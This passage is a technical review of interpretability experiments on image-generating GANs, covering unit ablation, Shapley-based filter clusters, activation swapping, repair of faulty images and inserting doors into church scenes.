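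But the same results would follow if some objects had more units than others. Zeroing 20 units would leave at least 11 of the dining-room generator's 31 table units active, or 45 of the living-room generator's 65 sofa units. The kitchen generator often drew large windows while its window unit was inactive. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) directly observed the effect of zeroing a fixed number of units. Zeroing the top 20 units on their ranking failed to remove a texture flaw from church pictures because those 20 didn't include some of the units that shared the flaw, but zeroing a hand-picked set of 15 removed it.

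On this second account, chairs should disappear if the experimenter zeroes 60 units instead of 20. But large ablations damage the whole image. Tousi and colleagues found that FID rose steeply as they zeroed more units of layer6 in Progressive GANs, and the trees and the church deteriorated along with the flaw. If the chairs disappeared but the rest of the room deteriorated too, the result would do little to support either account.

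A cleaner test would be to train the same generator on photographs of conference rooms, half of them without chairs, and see whether switching off 20 units is then enough to remove the chairs. The building-code argument also needs adjusting, because the generator learned from photographs, and a photograph of a bedroom may not show the window. The argument should use the share of training photographs that show a window, which a segmentation network could estimate.

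The church result fits the hypothesis poorly, since trees are optional beside a church, yet nearly half of the tree pixels survived. The comparison with conference rooms is loose, though, because Bau and colleagues chose the tree units by IoU and the conference-room units by the search. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a summary of the work, states that not every object has "a simple causal encoding", which fits either explanation.

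### Clusters of filters in a face generator

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) removed features from generated faces without a segmentation network or a list of objects. They trained a DCGAN, a small, early type of convolutional GAN, on the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs. The generator has six layers with 1,987 filters in total, and each filter's output is one unit. They studied 32 random faces.

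They scored the filters with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Start with every filter at zero and switch the filters on one by one in a random order $R$. When filter $m_i$ comes on, record how the pictures change, and then average that change over all possible orders:

$$\gamma(m_i) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[V\big(S_i(R)\cup\{m_i\}\big) - V\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

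Here $S_i(R)$ is the set of filters that are already on when $m_i$ joins them, and $V$ is the set of 32 images that the generator produces with only those filters on. The 1,987 filters have too many possible orders to try them all, so Dixit and colleagues sampled orders at random. Each filter's score is a set of 32 images showing how much the filter contributes to every pixel of every face.

The Shapley calculation improves on zeroing one unit at a time when units duplicate each other. Suppose either of two filters can draw teeth alone. Zeroing one changes nothing, because the other still works, so a simple ablation would give both a score of zero. In the Shapley calculation, each filter adds the teeth in the half of the orders where it comes on before the other, so each scores ½. However, two filters that each supplied half the teeth's brightness would get the same scores. Dixit and colleagues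 acknowledge that individual scores cannot reveal this kind of redundancy and that finding it would require analysing filters in pairs.

Next, they correlated the filters' score images with one another, ignored the sign of the correlations, and used the Louvain algorithm to group filters with similar contributions. The algorithm looks for groups whose members have stronger links with each other than with outsiders. Zeroing whole clusters had these effects:

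| Filters at zero | Change in the face |
|---|---|
| Brown-hair cluster | Brown hair turned blond |
| Blond-hair cluster | Blond hair turned brown |
| Teeth cluster | An open smile became a closed-lip smile, and the face stayed realistic |
| Eye and teeth clusters | The lips closed, and a dark shape appeared around the eyes |

Dixit and colleagues attribute the differences to what can replace each feature. A face without brown hair can have blond hair, and a smile without teeth can have closed lips, but nothing realistic can replace the eyes. They credit adversarial training for the realistic repairs. These are repairs only in a loose sense, because the generator's weights are fixed and it cannot react to the damage. When the teeth filters are set to zero, the remaining filters produce a closed mouth, perhaps because many of the training faces have one.

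The evidence consists of example faces from one small generator, with no count of how often each change occurs, but it bears on the hypothesis about conference rooms. Nearly every photograph of a face has eyes, so eyes are at least as essential to faces as chairs are to conference rooms, yet zeroing their filters ruined them. If the example is typical, even essential objects can be disrupted this way. Ablation may have worked here because the clusters could be any size and include filters from any layer, whereas Bau and colleagues zeroed 20 units in one layer.

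### Whether zero is a natural value

All these experiments replace units' activations with zeros. If a unit's activation ranges from 2 to 6 across all the pictures the generator can make, the later layers have never received a zero from it and were not trained to handle one. Trees might then vanish because the zeros disrupt the computation, not because the units carried information about trees.

In a Progressive GAN, a unit's value can be well below zero where it is least active, because the layers shrink negative results instead of setting them to zero. Zero is probably an ordinary value for many units, but an experimenter would have to check each unit's range to know.

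The problem is general. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common ways of altering a network's activations all produced activations unlike the natural ones. They consider some of these differences harmless, for example when the unnatural part has no effect on later layers. Others can activate a normally dormant pathway, and the output may then confirm the experimenter's hypothesis for the wrong reason.

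A good control would disturb the network just as much without removing anything in particular. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, built such a control for image classifiers. They replaced one block's output with its average, recorded the change in each channel, and then applied the same changes with the channels shuffled. In DeiT-Small, the real ablation of a block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled one. In the smallest MambaVision model, the average difference was between −0.044 and +0.016 points, so the small losses there came mostly from the size and location of the disturbance.

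Nobody appears to have run a shuffled control on the tree units, but disruption alone is hard to square with the tree results. A general disturbance should damage buildings as well as trees, but the buildings stayed intact. In their work on repairing faulty images, Bau and colleagues zeroed 20 random units as a comparison, and FID barely changed, from 43.16 to 43.17. The random units may have been only weakly active in those pictures, so the comparison isn't matched for the size of the change, but it shows that setting units to zero does not by itself ruin a picture.

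The objection applies more strongly to the Shapley scores. When filters are switched on in random order, on average about half of the others are still at zero when a given filter comes on. Much of each score therefore reflects the filter's effect in a badly damaged generator, whose output may not resemble a face. The cluster removals leave most of the network running and are easier to interpret.

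To preserve more of the normal picture, Tousi and colleagues scaled units down in proportion to how closely they matched a flaw, rather than switching them off completely. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) mentions work on other networks that replaces activations with ones taken from other inputs, or with values chosen to minimise distortion.

### Swapping in activations from another picture

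In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) replaced activations with those from another generated picture instead of with constants. They ran the generator on two separate latent vectors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and stopped at the same layer each time. They took the activations of a chosen set of units from the second run, kept the first run's activations for all the other units, and ran the later layers on the mixture. The result is a hybrid of the two pictures, made from values that the generator really produced at that layer.

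They call such an intervention faithful if every output is a picture that the unaltered generator could have made. It is certain to be faithful if the chosen units are *modular*, meaning that any values they can take can occur with any values of the other units. To find candidate sets of units, they swapped one unit at a time over many pairs of pictures and averaged the absolute change at each pixel. This gave an influence map for each unit, and they grouped units with similar maps.

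For BEGAN, a generator of face images, the groups corresponded roughly to hair, to the mouth, nose and outline of the eyes, and to the eyelids and shape of the face. Swapping the hair group gave one face the hair of another, but the effect was noticeable only when the swap covered two successive layers, which suggests that the units in one layer did not control hair by themselves. When 10,000 hybrids of each kind were compared with real photographs, their FIDs were 1.02, 1.14 and 1.16 times that of ordinary generated faces, so the swaps reduced quality only slightly.

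They also tried BigGAN, a larger generator that makes many kinds of object. Mixing a cock with an ostrich gave one bird in a changed setting. Mixing a koala with a teddy bear gave a teddy bear in a tree in one case and an animal with a teddy's texture and a koala's colour in another. The unaltered generator may never produce such an animal, so a swap can also create pictures outside its normal range.

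Grant and colleagues use a simple case to show how combining natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Besserve and colleagues prove that swaps are safe if the two groups of units depend on separate parts of the latent vector. In a Progressive GAN, all units of layer4 depend on all 512 random numbers, so the proof does not cover swaps there and one has to check the pictures.

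Swapping and zeroing also test different things. If setting 20 units to zero makes trees disappear, the generator was using those units to draw trees, at least with the rest of the layer unchanged. If swapping a set of units transfers hair from one face to another, that is evidence that the units carry the style of hair and that it can vary while the face stays the same. But a swap doesn't necessarily remove anything, since the result is another tree if the second picture also has one in the same place.

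Replacing an object with natural values requires knowing what the activations would be without it. *PandA* (2022) describes a way to get them by expressing the activations at each location as amounts of learned appearances, one of which corresponds to "background". Using the background appearance at an object's location removed objects in five generators and filled the gap to suit the surroundings.

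## Repairing faulty images by switching units off

Generators also produce faulty images. Tousi and colleagues sorted pictures from three Progressive GANs by hand and found visible faults in 17% of the churches, 39% of the faces and 41% of the bedrooms. Some churches were transparent, some faces had no neck and some bedrooms had no bed. If a few units cause such a fault, ablating those units should remove it, just as ablation removes trees.

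### Twenty units marked by eye

Bau and colleagues looked for such units in layer4 of a bedroom generator. For each of the layer's 512 units, they displayed the ten pictures that activated it most, out of a sample of 1,000, and marked the unit if those pictures had noticeable faults. They found 20 units in about ten minutes. This allowed little more than a second for each of the 512, so they can only have caught obvious faults.

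They then set the 20 units to zero. To measure the effect, they calculated FID by comparing 10,000 generated pictures with 50,000 photographs. They also paid online workers for 20,000 judgements of whether an altered picture looked more realistic than the original, using 1,000 pictures per method.

| Units set to zero | FID | Judgements in favour of the altered picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | |
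| 20 marked units | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units | 43.17 | 49.9% |

In their talk abstract, Bau and colleagues give different figures for what seems to be the same test. FID falls from 52.87 to 32.11 when the chosen units are switched off, and to 52.27 when random units are switched off instead. Raters prefer the repaired picture 79.0% of the time. They don't explain the difference there, but the relative drop in FID is similar, at 37% in the paper and 39% in the abstract.

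Bau and colleagues chose the 10,000 pictures most likely to have the fault, those in which the marked units were highly active. The figures therefore measure how well ablation repairs bad pictures, not the quality of the generator as a whole. A picture in which the 20 units are nearly inactive would hardly change. The paper's remark that this simple change beats the best GANs of the time is stronger than this test can support. Supporting it would require the FID of randomly drawn pictures with and without the 20 units, which would also show whether those units are useful elsewhere.

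### A realism score for each unit

To avoid marking units by hand, Bau and colleagues scored each unit with the single-unit FID, which they had also used to filter the older bedroom generator. They generated 200,000 pictures and, for each unit, compared the 10,000 that activated it most with 50,000 photographs. Most units scored well, but a few scored clearly worse. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, 10 were among the 20 that people had marked. Two sets of 20 units picked at random from the 512 would share fewer than one unit on average.

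Ablating the 20 worst-scoring units lowered FID to 27.6, almost as far as ablating the hand-marked set did. Ablating all 30 units in either set lowered it to 26.1. Removing the ten shared units may therefore account for most of the improvement, or the effects of removing the other units may overlap. Ablating only the shared ten would distinguish between these explanations.

A single unit's FID can be misleading because it compares the pictures that most activate the unit with the whole photograph collection. A unit active mainly in night scenes would score poorly even if every picture were flawless, since most of the photographs show daylight. Tousi and colleagues found that unit 134 in layer6 of a church generator had the fifth-worst FID of 512 units, yet the pictures that activated it looked natural.

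### Correcting six layers in turn

Tousi and colleagues first considered using the discriminator to find faulty pictures, since its training task was to tell generated pictures from real ones. But its scores for faulty and normal faces overlapped heavily. They trained a separate classifier instead:

1. They labelled 2,000 generated pictures as normal or faulty.
2. They added one trainable layer to an existing image classifier and taught it to distinguish faulty pictures, normal pictures and real photographs.
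3. They applied Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions that most affect a classifier's answer, to get a rough mask $L_a(x)$ of the fault in each faulty picture $x$.
4. They marked the region $A_u(x)$ where each unit was in the top 0.5% of its activations, and computed its IoU with the mask.

The average over the set $X_a$ of faulty pictures is the unit's defective score:

$$DS_u = \frac{1}{|X_a|}\sum_{x\in X_a}\frac{|A_u(x)\cap L_a(x)|}{|A_u(x)\cup L_a(x)|}$$

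The repair method works like dissection, except that the object class is "fault" and a classifier's heat map replaces the segmentation network. The classifier's mistakes therefore carry over into the mask.

Since zeroing units in layer6 alone either missed some faults or damaged the rest of the picture, Tousi and colleagues made gentler changes in several layers. Starting at layer1, they computed a layer's activations $h_u$, scaled down the 20% of units with the highest defective scores, and passed the result to the next layer, where they did the same, up to layer6. The scaling rule is

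$$h_u \leftarrow \lambda\,(1 - DS_u)\,h_u$$

with $\lambda = 0.9$ and the scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A unit with a score of 1 drops to zero, and a unit with 0.5 keeps 45% of its activation. With 512 units per layer, the procedure changes about 100 units in each of six layers. When they extended it to layer9 or layer12, FID rose sharply.

They tested each method on 1,000 faulty pictures per generator:

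| FID | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty pictures, unaltered | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units ablated | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units with the worst single-unit FID ablated | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units with the highest defective score ablated | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Gradual correction over six layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal generated pictures | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

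These scores use only 1,000 photographs and 1,000 generated pictures, so they aren't comparable with those of Bau and colleagues. Gradual correction closed 94% of the gap between faulty and normal pictures for churches, 64% for bedrooms and 23% for faces. Switching off random units made all three generators worse by about six points, whereas Bau and colleagues had seen no change. For faces, choosing units by their single-unit FID did more damage than choosing them at random.

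The face repairs did better with human raters than on FID. Raters found an improvement in 96% of 500 corrected faces, 86% of churches and 96% of bedrooms, though they relabelled only about half of the pictures in each group as normal. The two measures may differ on faces because the corrections reduced variety, which worsens FID but can't be noticed in a single picture. In some faces with a faulty background, the correction removed the person's glasses. Tousi and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned to associate glasses with faults. In other pictures, the correction changed the shape of the church or the angle of the face.

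Scaling activations only inside a mask made for each picture can limit side effects. This leaves the rest of the picture nearly untouched but requires running the classifier every time. The researchers also used individual masks for StyleGAN2, because its layers are harder to correct with one fixed list of units. The improvement was small, with FID for 100 faulty faces falling from 117.91 to 113.08.

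### Units with no nameable subject

None of these methods requires knowing what a faulty unit depicts. Tousi and colleagues tried to find out by averaging the featuremaps from the 20 pictures that activated a unit most, then passing the average through the later layers to generate an image. Some units produced a recognisable subject, but others produced a blur, and the pictures that activated them most had no obvious theme.

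Bau and colleagues found that zeroing the marked units improved the pictures, while zeroing random units did not. This supports the claim that the marked units cause faults, even though the only description that fits them is that the pictures in which they are most active look wrong. But "fault" is a viewer's category and may cover many unrelated failures. The results don't require the generator to have a common representation of them.

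Training should have weakened units that only made pictures worse, which raises the question of why they survive. Choi, Chang and Choi (2022), in *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, suggest that they are failed attempts at variety. Their analysis treats each unit at each location as a separate neuron. Using 30,000 random latent vectors, they measured how often each neuron's activation was above zero, and then zeroed those that were active in at most 30% of pictures. They needed no labels to choose the neurons. For the test, they sorted 10,000 StyleGAN2 faces by hand and used the 1,300 faulty ones:

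| Active neurons set to zero in layers 0, 1 and 3 | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 48.9 |
| Those active in at most 30% of pictures | 29.6 |
| Those active in at most 50% of pictures | 38.5 |
| Those active in more than 70% of pictures | 155.1 |
| A random 30% | 178.0 |

The comparison with random neurons is unfair because rarely active neurons are mostly inactive in any one picture, so zeroing them changes less. The results for single layers are more informative. In layer 0, zeroing random neurons lowered FID to 43.5, slightly more than zeroing the rarely active ones (44.9). In layer 3, zeroing the rarely active neurons gave an FID of 31.9, and zeroing random ones gave 55.4. The link between rarity and faults is therefore much stronger in layer 3, which has a 16×16 grid, than in layer 0, the 4×4 layer at the bottom.

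Out of 50,000 generated faces, Choi and colleagues also compared the 2,000 with the greatest number of rarely active neurons with the 2,000 that had the fewest. They measured precision, the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, and recall, the share of the variety in real pictures that the generated ones cover. The faces with many rarely active neurons had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.48, against 0.91 and 0.22 for the others. Because these neurons accompany both faults and variety, switching them off probably reduces both. In the example pictures, the ablation removed distorted hands beside a face but did not make the generator any better at drawing hands.

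Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, measured how rarely neurons were active around a single picture. They changed each number in the picture's latent vector up and down and recorded how soon a neuron's activation fell to zero. Neurons in faulty regions tended to have a sharp peak, while a neuron that helped draw a normal mouth stayed active over a wide range. In each layer up to layer4, they scaled down the 100 units with the sharpest average peaks, then scored the pictures on their similarity to real photographs. The score rose for five of seven generators but fell for the Progressive GAN bedrooms (from 1.017 to 1.002) and churches (from 1.012 to 1.000). Tousi and colleagues had made their largest gains on those two kinds of scene, so labelled examples may be worth the effort there, although the two experiments also differed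 in their pictures, layers and measures.

### A blob that moves

Some faults, such as the water-droplet blob in pictures from the original StyleGAN, have no fixed set of units to switch off. Tan, Wen and Yang (2021), in *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN*, ablated the unit in an 8×8 layer that was most active at the blob. The blob moved to another part of the picture, and when they ablated the unit most active there, the blob moved again. In a 128×128 layer, ablating units one at a time changed only the blob's colour or texture, and the blob stayed in place even when they ablated all but one of the units.

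Like Karras and colleagues, they blame the normalising step, and they estimate how much it amplifies a small spot. Suppose a spot with large values covers a fraction $\alpha$ of the map and the values elsewhere are close to zero. After normalisation, the spot's average value is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

After normalisation, a facial feature that covers a fifth of the map has a value of 2, while a spot that covers 4 of the 1,024 squares in a 32×32 map has a value of 16. Normalisation therefore amplifies small spots most, and later layers spread them to more units. If an ablation removes the strongest spot, another can take its place.

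Tan and colleagues also argue that the random noise added at each layer triggers the blobs, because changing the noise while keeping the same latent vector moved the blob without changing the face. Yet the generator they used for their ablations was trained without noise and still produced blobs. Noise can therefore influence where a blob appears, but it cannot be the only cause. The effective repairs changed the normalisation, and listing faulty units would not have revealed that this was the problem.

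### Repairs in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on faulty pictures mostly concerns diffusion models and repairs them in other ways. *DiffDoctor* (2025) and *DIAMOND* (2026) both use a detector that marks faulty pixels. *DiffDoctor* trains the model further with the detector's feedback, while *DIAMOND* leaves the weights unchanged and uses the detector to steer each picture as it forms. Dixit and colleagues still removed clusters of filters from GANs in 2025, but they did so to study what the filters contribute to a face, not to repair faults.

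The most similar method in diffusion models switches off neurons to keep the model from copying training images. *Finding NeMo* (2024) traced exact copying to a median of four neurons per prompt. Switching them off reduced the copying and made the pictures more varied, while switching off random neurons had no noticeable effect. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) found that exact copying was spread more widely. It weakened attention heads, the parallel parts of a layer that relate the picture to the words of the prompt. Weakening only selected heads lowered a measure of similarity to the training image to about 0.3 at best, while weakening all heads in the same blocks lowered it to about 0.1.

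Unusual activity inside a diffusion model is also a poor guide to what to switch off. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) zeroed the few channels with far larger values than the rest. The pictures lost fine detail, whereas zeroing the same number of random channels had almost no effect. In *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied image patches with abnormally large internal values. Leaving those patches out of the training loss slightly worsened FID, from 5.89 to 6.06, while adding extra slots to absorb the large values improved it to 4.58. Wu and colleagues conclude that the large values are a symptom of lost local detail, and that suppressing them does not restore that detail.

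## Adding a door to a church scene, and where it fails

Switching units off can show that they are necessary for a generator to draw an object, but not that they are sufficient. To test that, an experimenter has to force the units on where there is no door and see whether one appears. Bau and colleagues tried this on church scenes in 2018 and again, with some changes, in 2020. Doors often appeared on walls but almost never in the sky, and the reason for the difference is still unknown.

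### Twenty units at one location

Both experiments intervene in layer4 of the Progressive GAN for churches, with its 512 units and 8×8 grid. One insertion goes as follows:

1. Generate a picture from a random latent vector, but stop at layer4.
2. Choose one of the 64 locations.
3. Overwrite the values of 20 door units at that location with 20 fixed numbers. Leave the other 492 units there alone, and all 512 units at the other 63 locations.
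4. Run the remaining layers, and use the segmentation network to count the door pixels that the unaltered picture did not have.

The insertion changes 20 of the layer's 32,768 values, and the 20 numbers are the same whether the location lies on a stone tower, a hut or a cloud. The two versions differ in how Bau and colleagues chose the units, the numbers and the locations:

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
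| The 20 units | those that the search for a large causal effect selected | those with the highest IoU for doors |
| The value for each unit | its mean activation where doors occur | the level it exceeds at 1% of all positions |
| Locations | a random sample | all 64 locations in each of 10,000 pictures |

The 2018 value is specific to doors, while the 2020 value is the unit's threshold from dissection, which is the same for every class. Which value is higher depends on how much of the pictures doors cover. If a unit's highest activations all fall on doors and doors fill 5% of the total area, only the top fifth of door positions exceed the 1% level, so the 2020 value is high even for a door. If doors fill 1% instead, every door position exceeds that level, so the 2020 value is at the bottom of the range for doors, below the mean that the 2018 version would use.

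With either rule, each unit gets a value that it also reaches in ordinary pictures. But high door values may never occur alongside normal sky values in the other 492 units when the generator runs undisturbed. Grant and colleagues raised this problem about mixing activations that are natural only separately.

### Doors on walls, none in the sky

Bau and colleagues found that the insertion added no door in most locations. It worked on buildings, especially on bricks and windows, but failed on trees and in the sky. The 2020 version, with 640,000 insertions, gave the same pattern. Doors were easy to add on buildings, most of all on top of an existing window, and could hardly ever be added on trees or in the sky. The second experiment used different rules for choosing both the units and the values, so the pattern doesn't depend on one particular set of 20 numbers.

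Height could partly explain the low success rate in the sky, since the sky is at the top of nearly every picture and doors are near the bottom. It can't be the whole explanation, because insertion also fails in trees, which stand beside churches at the level where doors belong. *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (Bau, 2021) reports that no door appears in grass either, and grass is lower still. Comparing wall and tree locations in the same row of the grid would remove the effect of height.

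Where a door did appear, its size, angle, material and style suited the building. The project page of Bau and colleagues contrasts a big, heavy door facing left on a stone wall with a small curtained one facing right on a hut. Both edits inserted the same 20 numbers, so the differences in angle and material must have come from the rest of the feature map, which the later layers combined with the inserted values. This is better evidence for composition than a match between a unit and an object, because it separates the presence of a door from its appearance. The 20 units may still carry information about style in ordinary pictures, where their values vary from one door to the next, because fixing the values removes that variation.

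In one of the 2018 examples, the insertion enlarged an existing door instead of adding a new one. Counting door pixels does not distinguish this from adding a door to a blank wall, although enlarging an object is a lesser achievement than creating one. Counting separate door regions before and after each insertion would show the difference.

Some insertions could be wrongly counted as failures, because a segmentation network trained on real photographs, which don't show doors among the clouds, might not label a door there. Bau and colleagues also looked at the pictures themselves and measured the effect of the insertion inside the generator, which doesn't require a segmentation network.

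### Following the change through the later layers

For this tracing experiment, Bau and colleagues inserted the 20 door units at a sample of layer4 locations and compared each later featuremap with the one from the unaltered run. Units differ in their usual size, so a plain average would mostly reflect the few with large values. They therefore divided each unit's change by that unit's mean absolute activation and averaged the results over the layer. For a layer $\ell$ with $n_\ell$ units, this amounts to

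$$\Delta_\ell = \frac{1}{n_\ell}\sum_{u=1}^{n_\ell}\frac{\text{mean}_p\,|r'_{u,p} - r_{u,p}|}{\text{mean}\,|r_u|}$$

where $r_{u,p}$ is the activation of unit $u$ at position $p$ without the insertion and $r'_{u,p}$ the activation with it. If a unit has a usual size of 2 and changes by 0.1 on average, it contributes 0.05. A unit with a usual size of 0.2 and the same change contributes 0.5.

The change in the generator's features grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer12. Bau and colleagues also mapped the effect on layer14, the last layer before the output colours, for each place where they intervened. The same insertion had a larger effect near a building than near trees or sky. Because the generator's own features changed less near trees and sky, the failures there can't be explained only by the segmentation network overlooking doors.

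Part of the growth up to layer12 comes from geometry, because every 3×3 convolution spreads a change by one square in each direction. For a location at least two squares from the edge of the grid, the affected area can grow from 1.6% of the map in layer4 to 6% in layer5, 25% in layer8 and 35% in layer12. An average over the whole map would therefore rise even if the change grew no stronger at any position. But this spread can't explain the difference between backgrounds, because the area is the same for sky and wall. It also can't explain why the peak comes at layer12, because the area still grows a little after that. Layer12 is among the layers whose units match materials, edges and colours in a living-room generator, and a new door alters many edges.

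### Veto or outweighing

Bau and colleagues conclude that later layers can suppress a door that does not suit its surroundings. Bau's thesis describes a computational rule that keeps doors out of places where they make no sense, and in an interview with MIT News he compared it to an "if" statement in a program. On this account, a door inserted in the sky still produces door features in the layers after the insertion, but some later layer, whose units receive both those features and features of the surrounding sky, cancels the door.

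The alternative is that no door features ever form in the sky. The insertion changes 20 units, but the other 492 at that location still have the values that produce sky, and they outweigh the 20. The arithmetic of a single layer is enough for this. Take a unit in layer5 that helps to draw doors. Its value starts as a weighted sum of the activations around it, so the inserted units add roughly the same amount to the sum whatever the background. Suppose they add 3, in an invented example where everything else contributes −1 on a wall and −8 in the sky:

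| | Sum before | Sum after | Output before | Output after | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | −1 | 2 | −0.2 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Sky | −8 | −5 | −1.6 | −1 | 0.6 |

The layer shrinks negative sums to a fifth of their size, so the same push has nearly four times as much effect on the wall as on the sky. This example leaves out the rescaling that follows. If something similar happens in several layers in a row, they can produce a door on the wall and no visible change in the sky, without a door ever forming in the sky and then disappearing.

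A veto would use the same operations, since a convolutional network has no separate machinery for rules. The accounts differ on whether the layers just after the insertion contain something like a door. The phrase "if statement" suggests a check on a finished request, but the published results don't establish that such a check exists. Bau and colleagues say their method cannot yet explain why a door cannot go in the sky or how later layers suppress the signal.

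The later layers could have learned to cancel strong door features in the sky only if layer4 sometimes produced them there during training. If it never did, the later layers' response to an artificial insertion would be a by-product of other things they had learned. A learned veto is more plausible if the door units are sometimes highly active in ordinary pictures at places where no door appears, and an experimenter could count such cases without intervening.

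Outweighing easily explains why a door can be added where there is a window. A window is an upright, framed opening in a wall, so most of the 492 other units probably have values close to those at a door, and changing 20 units can be enough to produce a door. A veto triggered by the absence of a wall could also allow a door there, but this explanation would need a further reason why a window is a better place than the rest of the building.

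In the supplement to the 2018 paper, Bau and colleagues note that setting all the units at a location to their average door values tends strongly to produce a door. This changes the other 492 units as well as the 20, so any unit that represents sky drops to its usual level at a door. If this also worked in the sky, and not just on walls, then the other 492 units at that location must be what normally prevents a door from appearing there.

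Bau and colleagues do not report how often this full insertion succeeds on each background, but their procedure suggests that it sometimes fails. Their search for door units excluded door-free locations where a full insertion would not create a door, which would be unnecessary if it worked everywhere. Where even 512 door values produce no door, the neighbouring locations or the later layers must be responsible.

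The filter also affects the 2018 result because the search tested candidates only where a door was possible, so it did not select for units that would help turn sky into wall. A set of 20 units chosen for their effect in the sky might be quite different and work better there. This objection does not apply to the 2020 units, which Bau and colleagues chose by IoU, but IoU favours units that are active on doors and does not measure what would have to change around a door.

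In the thesis, Bau measured how much the neighbours matter, though for a different purpose. He cut patches out of a feature map, ran the later layers on each patch alone, and used FID to compare the results with same-sized crops from complete pictures. An isolated patch usually produced the same object as it did in its normal surroundings. Bau treated the features at each place as largely independent of their neighbours from layer4 upwards in Progressive GANs and from layer6 to layer11 in StyleGAN2, because the dependence he measured in those layers was low.

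This makes it less likely that the surrounding sky prevents a door from appearing, and more likely that something in the patch itself does. But Bau's patches came from undisturbed pictures, in which all 512 units were consistent with one another. After an insertion, 20 units have values that suit a door and the rest have values that suit sky. Neighbouring locations may have more influence over a location whose own features conflict in this way.

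A useful next experiment would be to repeat the full insertion at sky locations and report the results by background. This would show whether the obstacle lies at the location itself or around it. It would not distinguish veto from outweighing, because overwriting all 512 units also removes the local sky features that might trigger a veto, so a door could appear under either account.

To separate these two explanations, an experimenter would have to look for signs of the door in the layers between the insertion and the final image. Successful insertions on walls give an average pattern of change for each layer. The experimenter would then insert the same 20 values in the sky and measure how strongly that pattern appears in layer5, layer6 and so on. If later layers suppress the door, the pattern should start out nearly as strong as on a wall and then weaken sharply. If the sky features outweigh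 the door units, it should be weak from layer5 onwards. The normalised change in the tracing experiment can't distinguish these cases, because it measures how much the features change but not whether they change towards a door.

Changing the weights instead of the activations might also show where the obstacle lies, but a door in the sky seems hard to add that way too. *Rewriting Generative Networks* (Bau, 2020), a set of slides on editing a generator's weights, presents a door in a patch of sky above a rooftop as "a difficult case".

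### Which objects depend on which surroundings

Psychologists have a general account of how objects depend on one another that extends beyond doors on churches. In this account, large, mostly fixed *anchor objects* predict which smaller objects will be nearby and where. For instance, a sink predicts a toothbrush. A *diagnostic object* predicts the type of room, and the same object can be both anchor and diagnostic.

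In *Anchor objects drive realism while diagnostic objects drive categorization*, Kallmayer and Võ (2024) applied these ideas to the output of five Progressive GANs, trained on bedrooms, conference rooms, dining rooms, kitchens and living rooms. They took 150 generated pictures without discarding the faulty ones, added 150 photographs, and showed each picture for either 50 or 500 milliseconds. In the first experiment, 50 people judged whether each picture was real and then rated the generated ones for realism. In the second, 44 people named the type of room.

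A segmentation network listed the objects in each picture. Each object received two scores, based on statistics from a large set of labelled images: how often it serves as an anchor in that type of room, and how strongly it indicates that type of room. Each picture's two scores were the highest of each kind among its objects.

When people saw an image for 50 milliseconds, they could barely tell generated rooms from real ones, scoring 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At 500 milliseconds, they scored 0.92. Pictures with strong anchor objects were more likely to pass as real at both durations, and the generated ones also received higher ratings. Diagnostic objects did not significantly affect the ratings, but they made the type of room easier to name, which anchors did not.

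The link between anchors and realism held for photographs as well as generated pictures, so it may reflect how people judge scenes more than how a generator builds them. The effect was also small, explaining about 3% of the variance in ratings after allowing for the other factors. Kallmayer and Võ didn't insert any objects, and they excluded structural elements such as doors and windows before scoring the pictures. Their results therefore don't show that a generator needs an anchor before it can draw the smaller object.

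One pair to try is a stove and the exhaust hood above it. In a kitchen generator, an experimenter could activate the units for the hood above a stove, then repeat this in the same picture after ablating the stove. If the hood appears only when the stove is present, its units depend on the stove. If it appears both times, the wall and the hood's height in the picture may be enough. The reverse experiment, inserting a stove beneath an existing hood, would test whether the dependence runs in only one direction, as it should if the stove is the hood's anchor.

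Other researchers have trained networks specifically to predict where an object can go. *Context-Aware Synthesis and Placement of Object Instances* (2018) describes a GAN that takes a map of a street scene with each region labelled as road, sky, building and so on. It learns where pedestrians and cars could plausibly appear, and generates an outline for each with a fitting size, pose and shape. This GAN receives the surroundings as explicit labels, whereas the effect of surroundings in the church generator has to be inferred from where insertions fail.

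Newer image editors do not reliably place objects well without such help. *EraseDraw* (Canberk et al., 2024) shows examples of editors altering the whole scene, replacing existing objects or misjudging spatial relations when asked to add something. To address this, Canberk et al. erase objects from real photographs with a model that fills in the gap, then train an editor to reverse the step. Each photograph thus provides an example of an object in its real position.

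Such examples show only where objects belong. *Generative Location Modeling for Spatially Aware Object Insertion* (Yun, Abati and colleagues, 2024) also trains a model on implausible locations, which it learns to rank below plausible ones. Given a background picture and the name of an object, the model outputs the coordinates of a box, and a separate model then draws the object inside it. With these steps separated, placement was accurate enough to beat editors that work from written instructions alone. The church generator had no separate step for choosing a location, and its training photographs showed doors only where builders had put them.

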